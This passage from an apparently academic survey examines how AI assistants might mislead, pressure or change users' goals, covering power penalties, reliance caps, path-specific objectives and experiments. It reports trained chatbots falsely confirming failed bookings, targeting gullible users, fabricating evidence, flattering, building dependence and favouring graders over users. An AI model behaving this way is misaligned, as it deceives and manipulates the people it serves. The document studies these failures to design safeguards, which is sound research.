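Harms considered two patches. One is to delete the subtracted half and maximize only the first half. In the example, obedience would then score 1 and sabotage 0. But if a person's instructions were ambiguous, the AI would do best by serving what simple, typical values have in common. As Turner argued, power helps achieve most goals, so the AI might accumulate it until the person clarified their instructions.

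The other patch keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values to serve as the person's real values in the second half. The person's actions there no longer always match their values, and the AI gains much less by checking for a match. In the example, obedience would score 0.5 and sabotage 0.25. Harms believed that this removed the specific incentive, but it made the formula more complicated, kept the dangerous minus sign and no longer cleanly captured what power means. He decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale, and added warnings to his original posts. As far as he knew, no other researcher who read his work had noticed the error, though few had checked the mathematics.

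The error is in the measure of power and doesn't affect the manipulation scores for Ana's messages. In the original example, one of the two projects always goes ahead, so the assistant can't ruin both, and the subtracted term is 0.5 whatever the assistant does. Without that term, Ana's power is her average chance of getting the project she wants, and each message reduces it by as much as before.

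Harms's original observation therefore still holds, because changing Ana's goals doesn't reduce her power and only a separate term can measure the change. But a better formula for power wouldn't help the assistant tell brainwashing from an honest conversation. The two differ in how Ana came to want B, and the similarity term depends only on what she ends up wanting.

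## The case for limiting the agent's influence instead

Designers could limit how far the assistant can influence Ana, whatever it says, so that they don't have to judge what she ends up wanting. They could also calculate the assistant's reward so that it gains nothing by changing her goals. Neither approach requires a new penalty.

### An adviser that can only talk

An old proposal in AI safety, known as boxing, is to limit the harm an AI can do by letting it answer questions but not act, so that people can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that people have this freedom in a single exchange but may lose it over a long relationship. A driver might check an assistant's directions at first, stop checking because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone, even though the driver's goals haven't changed.

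In Oberman's model, reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the adviser's messages. With probability ε the person does what the message recommends, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. The messages also change reliance:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) × εₜ + η × (1 − εₜ)

Here εₜ is reliance in round t, δ is the rate at which it fades, and η is how strongly the current message builds it. η is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering or engaging message. The factor 1 − εₜ slows the growth as reliance approaches 1. If η is 0.01 and reliance starts at 0 and doesn't fade, it reaches 0.01 after one message, 0.0199 after two, and about 0.63 after 100. Oberman leaves the quality of the advice out of the equation to find limits that hold however bad the advice is.

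Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee for each goal, whatever the adviser says. The calculation assumes that the person follows the best plan they can make without using the messages, and that the adviser sends the messages that are worst for that goal. Whichever project Ana wants, the worst assistant always recommends the other one, so she gets the one she wants with probability 0.95 × (1 − ε). That is 0.95 with no reliance, 0.855 at 10% reliance and 0.095 at 90%.

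If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, which is Oberman's echo assumption, more reliance never raises this guarantee. Suppose Ana's reliance rises from 10% to 30%. In a third of the cases where she follows the assistant, it can send the same harmful messages as before. In the rest, it can recommend whatever she would have picked herself. The results are then the same as at 10%, so a hostile assistant can do at least as much damage at 30%. The argument fails without the assumption. If the assistant could only recommend A and Ana wanted A, following it would prevent her occasional mistakes, and more reliance would raise her guarantee. The assumption seems realistic for a language model, which can recommend almost anything.

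The measure is pessimistic by design. An assistant that always recommends what Ana would have chosen doesn't leave her worse off, but her guarantee still falls as she relies on it more, because she couldn't resist if it changed. Oberman compares this to the republican idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

The model leaves out people who use advice to make their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. This is a serious omission in Ana's case, because she still makes her own choice after misinformation or goal change. Only pressure fits the model well, so a limit on reliance could fail to restrict misinformation and goal change.

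### When building reliance pays

Oberman's adviser earns approval from its user. In each round it can either answer as helpfully as possible or send a message that builds dependence. Such a message earns less approval immediately, but it makes the user rely on the adviser more, and a more reliant user second-guesses the adviser less and rates the same answers higher.

In Oberman's main example, a dependence-building message costs 0.1 in approval and has an η of 0.01. Full reliance would add 1 to the approval for every round, the discount rate is 0.95, and reliance doesn't fade during a session. After each session, a reset returns reliance to zero. The first dependence-building message raises reliance to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. A 15-round session has 14 later rounds, so the message returns:

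0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This is less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message, so the best policy is to answer every time. A sixteenth round raises the return to about 0.102, which makes sending the message worthwhile.

The adviser's motive to build dependence appears abruptly at 16 rounds, but the harm increases gradually. In a 16-round session, the adviser sends just one dependence-building message because a second would return only 0.096. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

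| Session length | Dependence-building messages | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 11% |
| 100 rounds | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

The adviser sends these messages at the start, when there is the most reliance left to gain, and then only answers. The more weight it gives to the future, the longer it keeps sending them. At a discount rate of 0.99 and with no reset, it stops at about 90% reliance. At rates below about 0.91, it never starts. An adviser with the same reward function could therefore behave well throughout a short test and build dependence in a long deployment.

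The result assumes that reliance raises approval, since otherwise the adviser would gain nothing by building it. The evidence for this is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested preference models, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. These models neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged replies that could disempower users, although users themselves may favour such replies in the short term. Oberman's example explains why an adviser might build reliance, but it assumes without explanation that the adviser would use that reliance badly, by recommending an easy task over the harder one the person values.

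### What a check, a cap and a reset achieve

Every message would pass a pre-deployment check that it can't change a person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance on the adviser. Someone who follows the adviser 1% of the time can't change more than 1% of their behaviour by following it, and the messages would still pass if reliance rose to 47%. Certifying that reliance starts at zero doesn't help either, since the adviser's messages raise it afterwards. Oberman proves that no bound based only on the starting level of reliance, regardless of how far ahead the adviser plans, can rule out an almost total loss of the guarantee. The loss won't necessarily be large in every deployment.

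A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level throughout the relationship. With a cap of 10%, Ana can still guarantee the project she wants with probability 0.855. The general bound is much weaker, because one bad step can affect many later ones. If each round is worth between 0 and 1, the guarantee falls by at most:

cap / (1 − γ)²

At a discount rate of 0.95, the most a person can get in total is 20. A 1% cap allows a loss of up to 4, a fifth of that maximum, while a 5% cap allows a loss of up to the full 20, so the bound no longer rules out any loss. These are worst cases, and the loss in Oberman's main example is much smaller. The adviser also still has a motive to build reliance up to the cap.

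Resetting the adviser after a short enough session removes its motive to build dependence, because it doesn't have time to make up for what it loses by doing so. But designers would need to know how fast reliance grows. If the growth rate η were 0.1 instead of 0.01, building dependence would benefit the adviser in sessions of only three rounds. Resets also don't limit the reliance that a trusting user brings to each session, or that an adviser builds for some other reason.

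Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but Ana would be just as inclined to follow the assistant afterwards. If her habit survived, an assistant that valued later sessions would still gain by strengthening it. Designers would then have to shorten the period over which the assistant's reward counts, as well as wiping its memory. The training method in *MONA* (2025) does something similar. The agent learns only from its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of whether each step seems useful for later. It has no reason to learn a long strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, but it could still learn to press Ana into B with a single message if that earned an immediate reward.

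Neither caps nor resets restore value already lost through the adviser's steering. Oberman shows this with a world that has a good state and a bad state from which nobody can return. If a cap holds reliance at 5% and the adviser always steers towards the bad state, the adviser has a 5% chance of succeeding in each round. After 50 rounds, the chance that the world is still in the good state is about 8%. Resets don't prevent this if the adviser can rebuild some reliance in each session. If B committed Ana's office to a long lease, the lease would still bind her after she stopped listening to the assistant.

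Both safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap blocks good advice along with bad and a reset discards useful memory. A cap also requires someone to measure reliance, and *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites reviews that find no consensus on how to measure it over repeated interactions. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) treats reliance, competence, judgement and agency as separate parts of a person's state, so a cap on one could miss changes in the others. Oberman adds that the people who enforce the cap may also rely on AI.

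### Reliance as a form of power

Oberman defines the adviser's power as how far it could move events from what would have happened without it. In any single round, this power is proportional to reliance on the adviser. An adviser that builds dependence is therefore seeking power, much as Turner would expect, and a power penalty that measured this reliance could stop it.

In Oberman's example without resets, the first dependence-building message loses the adviser 0.1 and gains it 0.19, so the adviser comes out 0.09 ahead by raising reliance by 0.01. If the designers penalized each increase in reliance by slightly more than 9 times its size, the adviser would do best by only answering. But this penalty would not limit existing reliance on an adviser that people already trusted, whereas a cap limits both existing reliance and further increases.

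### Losing skill without a motive

Oberman leaves changes in people's goals to future work and assumes that their unaided skill stays constant. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) study what happens when that skill changes. In their model, people improve through practice and lose skill when they hand tasks to an AI. They delegate more when the AI performs better than they do and less when it performs worse.

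This feedback produces two stable outcomes. People either become fully skilled and stop delegating, or delegate everything and lose the skill. With the researchers' illustrative settings, the threshold for someone exactly as skilled as the AI is delegating one-third of their tasks at the start. They end up skilled if they start at 30%, but lose the skill if they start at 40%. A more capable AI causes more people to lose the skill and makes delegating seem helpful for longer.

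Oberman expects that neither a cap nor a reset would limit the harm from lost skill. That seems right for resets, since wiping an AI's memory doesn't give people back the practice they missed. But it seems too pessimistic about caps, because a cap would preserve some of the practice that maintains skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who never delegates more than 10% of their tasks eventually has a skill of at least about 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. This figure is only illustrative, since delegating a task isn't quite the same as following advice and the researchers didn't fit their model to data.

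In this model, people lose skill because the AI does their work well, even though nobody has a motive to make them less capable. A safeguard that only removed an AI's reason to weaken people would therefore not prevent the loss.

### Removing the reward for changing goals

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove an agent's motive for manipulation without requiring designers to decide what people should want. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

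The method builds on a definition in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). An agent can have an incentive to control something only if its decision affects that thing and that thing affects its reward. For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks can change users' opinions, and their opinions affect what they click. The paper proposes making it choose posts according to what users would have clicked with their original opinions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) discusses a related design, in which a question-answering system is rewarded as if nobody had read its answer, so it gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy.

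A path-specific objective extends this to a series of decisions. Designers choose the delicate variables and a default action, such as staying silent. They estimate how the delicate variables would develop under the default and use those estimates to calculate the agent's reward. The agent is still rewarded for affecting its goal in ways that don't depend on changing the delicate variables.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other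 reason, the agent takes the short route. The objective stops the agent from moving the person to get more reward, but doesn't make it keep the person out of the river.

For Ana's assistant, the result depends on what the designers treat as delicate. The table gives the chance of B that would be used to calculate the assistant's reward, with silence as the default.

| Message | Ordinary reward | Goals delicate | Goals and beliefs delicate | Goals, beliefs and choice delicate |
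|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Misinformation | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pressure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Goal change | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If only Ana's goals are treated as delicate, the assistant gains nothing by changing them, but it still does best by pressuring her. Treating her beliefs as delicate too removes the reward for misinformation, and treating her choice as delicate removes the reward for pressure. With all three treated as delicate, the assistant gains nothing by influencing her decision, even through honest advice. Designers who wanted it to inform her would have to reward that separately.

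Unlike Harms's similarity term, a path-specific objective gives the assistant no reason to avoid honest conversations that might change Ana's goal. But it also leaves the assistant indifferent if something misleading changes her mind.

A commenter on *counterfactual control incentives*, a post discussed below, gives an example in which removing the incentive changes what a recommender does. A website shows up to five posts in a row, and a user leaves after declining one. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore earn 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the recommender has to assume that the user's opinion of pandas stays the same, it expects only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows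 cats.

### Changing goals by accident

An agent that gains nothing by changing people's goals may still change them while doing something else. Suppose Ana's assistant also writes the office newsletter, and earns an extra 0.01 for including a moving story about the people B would help. The story makes Ana want B with probability 0.9. With her goals treated as delicate, the assistant counts the chance of B as 0.05 whether or not it includes the story. It therefore includes the story for the extra 0.01, and the chance that her original goal is met falls to 14%. Harms's score would penalize the story heavily, but the path-specific objective ignores its effect on her.

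Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require delicate things to be stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already hear arguments from many directions. But if the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalize them, a recommender could radicalize them just by recommending what interests them. Farquhar and colleagues have no general way to prove that something is stable.

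"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" tests the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives reduced but didn't eliminate the change in users' preferences, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed preferences somewhat. An accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people the topics they already liked.

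Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a harder objection in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). Their example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who has an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. The designers tell the AI to choose opponents based on what it predicts players would buy if their opinions of the weapons hadn't changed.

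But watching the opponent also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the AI's data, players who have seen the mace in use always know more about it and rate it more highly, so the AI can't tell whether they buy it because of the knowledge or the opinion. If it attributes the purchases to knowledge, holding opinions constant makes no difference to its predictions, and it keeps matching new players against opponents with maces.

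Ana's assistant could make the same mistake if the messages that changed people's goals also taught them about B. It might predict that what Ana learned would lead her to choose B even if her goal hadn't changed, and so keep sending the message. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because nobody observes what Ana would do if she learned everything in the message but kept the same goal. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions, although designers can calculate them in a simulation.

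Researchers who had worked on the original definition replied to Armstrong and Gorman, agreeing that an agent may influence something as a side effect without having an incentive to control it. They adopted the term "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction clearer. Armstrong thought their reply understated the danger, because an agent that confuses the two causes can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

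## Do AI systems learn to steer people when power brings them nothing?

If Turner is right that agents would mislead or pressure people mainly to gain power, a power penalty removes most of the harm. But if an ordinary reward for clicks, sales or approval is enough to teach a system to mislead people, the penalty will not prevent that harm. Several experiments are relevant here because the systems trained in them had no resources to gather and little or no future in which to use them.

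### Learners that change their own users

A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learners begin to use the second method. In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward on the next move by 1. The researchers set the discount rate to 0, so only immediate reward counted and the agent should never have cooperated.

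Ordinary learners behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents trained this way in large populations often cooperated. The selection favoured agents whose actions had raised their own next reward, even though their learning rule gave no weight to future reward.

The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where showing people an article made them more interested in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and across 20 runs users' interests drifted faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that a change of training method can lead a system to exploit it. They also tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that the learners couldn't benefit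 from changes they had made. This largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news service.

The recommender did gain power in one sense, because it became better able to score well with its users. A penalty with the task as its auxiliary goal could register this, but only if it counted rewards further ahead than the learner does. In the game, an agent can get at most 0.5 on its next move if it has just cooperated and at most −0.5 if it has just defected, so a penalty that counts the next move's reward registers a gain of 1 from cooperating. At the agent's own discount rate of 0, future reward is worth nothing and the penalty is zero.

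### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training, and each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. Within a few rounds of training it had learned to do the following:

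- It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent, and even advised them on how to do it.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- It played down the consequences to users who were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and more of them went ahead.
- It agreed strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

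The false booking confirmation is misinformation, and talking someone out of a trip is an attempt at goal change.

In a further test, only 2% of the users who wanted to do something harmful would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original.

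It is hard to see how the chatbot could have gained power in the single-exchange conversations. Encouraging someone to steal brings it no money or access, and the conversation ends with the rating. Even a penalty with approval as its auxiliary goal would be zero, because all the reward is immediate. Turner's last formula relied on the assumption that collecting reward one step at a time is safe, and these results are good evidence that it isn't safe when the reward is approval.

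A power penalty is more likely to work in the smoking case. Williams and colleagues designed the setting so that users who smoked enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, so the chatbot's first message made it better able to earn approval. A penalty could apply to that increase, but it would also apply to good advice that left the user happier. The researchers also call this setting unrealistic.

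They tried two remedies unrelated to power. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking.

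The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to be easy to exploit, though the targeting result requires only a small minority of real users to be like them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, provides some evidence from practice. It describes thumbs-up ratings as unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

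### Rewarding persuasion itself

Training models to win sales or votes can have the same effect as training them to win approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

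More recently, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. One model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. The prosecutor was given a fixed list of evidence, which made it possible to identify invented evidence. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

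When a juror's belief began at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised it by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after 100 training steps. The model's invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. It also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks it hadn't been trained on. Some legitimate methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication.

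Not all of this was deliberate, because the models became worse at recognizing their own fabrications as false as training went on. The researchers then trained the models to detect fabrications almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

The prosecutor gains power in the sense that it can more easily get a conviction from a half-convinced juror. But a penalty on such gains would be zero for the last message, because the prosecutor has nothing left to do afterward, so it could save its fabrications for that message. Penalizing the tactics themselves worked better. Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic, so using one increased the prosecutor's reward only if it moved the juror by more than 0.3. The number of such tactics fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Persuasiveness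 improved by only about 27%, whereas rewarding belief alone, with a simpler prompt, had improved the smaller model's by about 75%. Penalizing tactics requires a judge that can recognize deception, and Turner had hoped to avoid needing one.

This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems mislead people mainly to gain power, but it doesn't refute Turner's narrower conjecture, which concerns catastrophes.

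### Flattery without a plan

Flattery can grow in training without any strategy at all. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat training on human preferences as reweighting the replies a model already gives. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with probability p. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight that increases with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If agreeing replies have an average weight of W₁ and correcting replies have an average weight of W₀:

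change in agreement = p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₀) / (pW₁ + (1 − p)W₀)

For example, if p is 0.3, W₁ is 1.5 and W₀ is 1, agreement rises from 30% to about 39%. The formula doesn't include the model's later abilities, so a power penalty would add nothing to it unless agreeing and correcting left the model with different abilities.

Whether flattery increases or decreases depends on which replies score higher. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and the agreeing replies scored higher on 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the scores of agreeing replies just enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing, but this requires reliably detecting both agreement and false beliefs.

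The pressure towards flattery in real preference data seems fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared replies that people preferred with those they rejected. In three datasets, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

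The researchers also trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness, or the opposite values. Emphasizing the values produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for their opposites, even though the researchers had selected values likely to increase it. Giving a model a short profile of the user had a larger effect, increasing unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers supply such profiles, so a penalty on the assistant's own actions wouldn't apply to them, even if they made the assistant more persuasive.

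Some models may also have learned to pursue what their grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested for this by training two copies of a model on documents that implied opposite grader preferences, then comparing how the copies behaved. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The study didn't test persuasion, but a system like this would have a direct reason to influence any person who graded it.

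### The missing experiment

These conversations were short, and Oberman's adviser has no reason to build reliance unless sessions are longer. Williams and colleagues tried up to 10 steps, but training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. Turner's account might fit long relationships better, because an assistant then has time to use the trust it gains.

No published experiment seems to have put a power-penalized agent among real or simulated people it could persuade. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) reuses the gridworlds with the crate and the pacing human. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses a different problem, penalizing agents for letting other artificial agents hold power over them.

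Overman and Bayati (2026) came closer in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which used a penalty similar in form to AUP in text adventure games whose annotations mark deception and other ethical violations. In one game, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. But the penalty measures how much five overseeing models' scores for an action differ from their scores for the safest alternative, not the agent's power. The agent also chooses from a short list of actions and can't try out its own arguments on anyone.

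A proper test could start from the two-project example. Language models would play several hundred people like Ana, each with a preferred project and reasons for it. An assistant would earn a reward of 1 whenever project B went ahead, and could send a few messages before each decision. Researchers would train it with each kind of penalty, at many strengths. They would record whether people got what they originally wanted, how well they could have pursued either goal, what they wanted afterwards, and the assistant's measured power. Because the people would be simulated, the researchers could restart a conversation from the same point with a different goal, or with the assistant silent.

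In half of the runs, each person would make one decision and the run would end. In the other half, the same person would later set the assistant's budget, so persuasion could bring it lasting power. Some people should start out mistaken about which project suits them. Otherwise, a penalty that silenced the assistant would look like a success.

Ana's case suggests why that matters. If the auxiliary goals are "A is done" and "B is done" and the comparison runs until she has picked, a severity of 1 (ignoring the divisor) removes the AI's incentive to misinform her, pressure her or change her goals. It also removes the incentive to give her honest advice that moves her towards B.

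The five positions make different predictions:

| Position | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting power is enough | A penalty that tracks the assistant's real power stops it from using persuasion to win a bigger budget. | It still wins control of the budget at every severity that allows useful work. |
| The penalty has a gap | With unrelated auxiliary goals, the assistant manipulates people at every severity. | A broad set of random auxiliary goals stops the manipulation. |
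| Measure people's abilities | An ability penalty prevents more misinformation and pressure than a power penalty, and permits more honest advice. | It does no better, perhaps because it predicts people's behaviour badly. |
| Protect people's goals too | Under an ability penalty, the assistant turns to changing what people want. | Goal change stays rare without a separate penalty. |
| Limit the agent's influence | An assistant that gains nothing by influencing people stops steering them. | It steers them as a side effect of other work, or stops giving useful advice. |

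The booking chatbot, which switched from lying to discouraging the trip, gives some reason to expect the turn to goal change.

Heitzig and Potham say that their approach needs testing with real people, and the same is true here. Researchers can't restart a conversation with a real person, so they would have to randomly assign people to a silent, honest or penalized assistant and compare the groups. They could keep the stakes low by asking people to choose which of two charities receives a small donation.

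## How much do people lose through AI influence?

If an assistant can manipulate people without raising its measured power, how serious that is depends on how much people lose. Trials with real people give part of the answer, but most didn't measure how well people could get what they wanted. Instead, they recorded people's opinions, what they did, how often they answered correctly or how well they managed alone.

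### Opinions and donations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. AI moved their agreement about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The corresponding figures were 4.7 points for ordinary crowd workers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

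The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

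The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

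People in these trials had agreed to a long conversation about a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built the chatbot and, after a month of ordinary use, randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

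Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale built from three questions, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth as large as the open one.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned. Brief mentions also seem to persuade poorly. The chatbot tried to persuade users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings to raise the subject in more than twice as many conversations as users whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less keen to keep using it.

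This is good evidence that a company would struggle to shift political views by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues note that they kept the instruction restrained and didn't train the model to persuade, so a determined company might do better. But people are protected mostly because they seldom discuss the topic with a chatbot, whereas Ana is asking the assistant about the decision it is trying to influence. Her situation is closer to the single conversation that moved people by 21 points.

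### Why a changed opinion may be a gain

None of these figures measures whether people were worse off afterwards. Suppose 100 people choose between projects A and B, and each project would serve the goals of 50 of them. At first 40 pick B, five of them by mistake, and 60 pick A, 15 of them by mistake. An assistant then persuades 21 people to switch to B. If its advice is accurate, the 21 include all 15 who picked A by mistake, plus six who should have stayed with A. If it misleads them, all 21 should have stayed with A.

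| | Pick B | Pick the project that serves their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 40 | 80 |
| After accurate advice | 61 | 89 |
| After misleading advice | 61 | 59 |

An opinion survey would record a 21-point shift in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to know what each person was trying to achieve.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, similarly count manipulation as harmful in its process even if it fails, but harmful in its outcome only if it changes the person's beliefs or actions to their detriment. Their trials, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, measured changes in beliefs and actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, as a stand-in for harmful outcomes.

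They also found that manipulative language is a poor guide to influence. In conversations about public policy, telling the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%. But the model was no more persuasive than one with the same hidden goal that was told not to deceive. A designer who penalized only the tactics might therefore leave much of the influence in place.

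Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring a lost ability. They gave 233 people everyday dilemmas with one good option and three harmful ones, and had them rate the options before and after talking to an assistant. In emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant was secretly steering them, and in 12.8% when a neutral assistant was trying to help. They moved to the good option in 11.7% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.2% with the neutral one. About 86% called the manipulative assistant helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral one.

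These differences are large, and the users mostly didn't notice the cause. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, so nobody suffered for a bad choice. The researchers also decided which option was best, in effect giving everyone the same goal, so the trial doesn't show how people would have done with other goals.

### Wrong answers and lost practice

Accuracy is easier to score because the correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on what people want. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, while people who could consult it answered 10% correctly. Average confidence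 rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, and the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 17% to 1%.

Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost. People without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, losing about 8 cents on average over six questions. People with AI got 17% right and declined 2%, losing about 38 cents. Those who wanted the money were therefore less able to get it with the assistant than without it, and would have done better to decline every question.

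Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, likewise found that faulty AI consistently reduced accuracy, even when people had an incentive to be right. Neither result shows how often people receive faulty advice. Stronger models often answered all but the hardest of Marcoccia's film questions correctly, and people benefit from following good advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% in an art task, and from 51% to 44% among professionals in a dermatology task. In the art task, the people who held up best against wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so a test that used only wrong advice could not distinguish good judgement from stubbornness.

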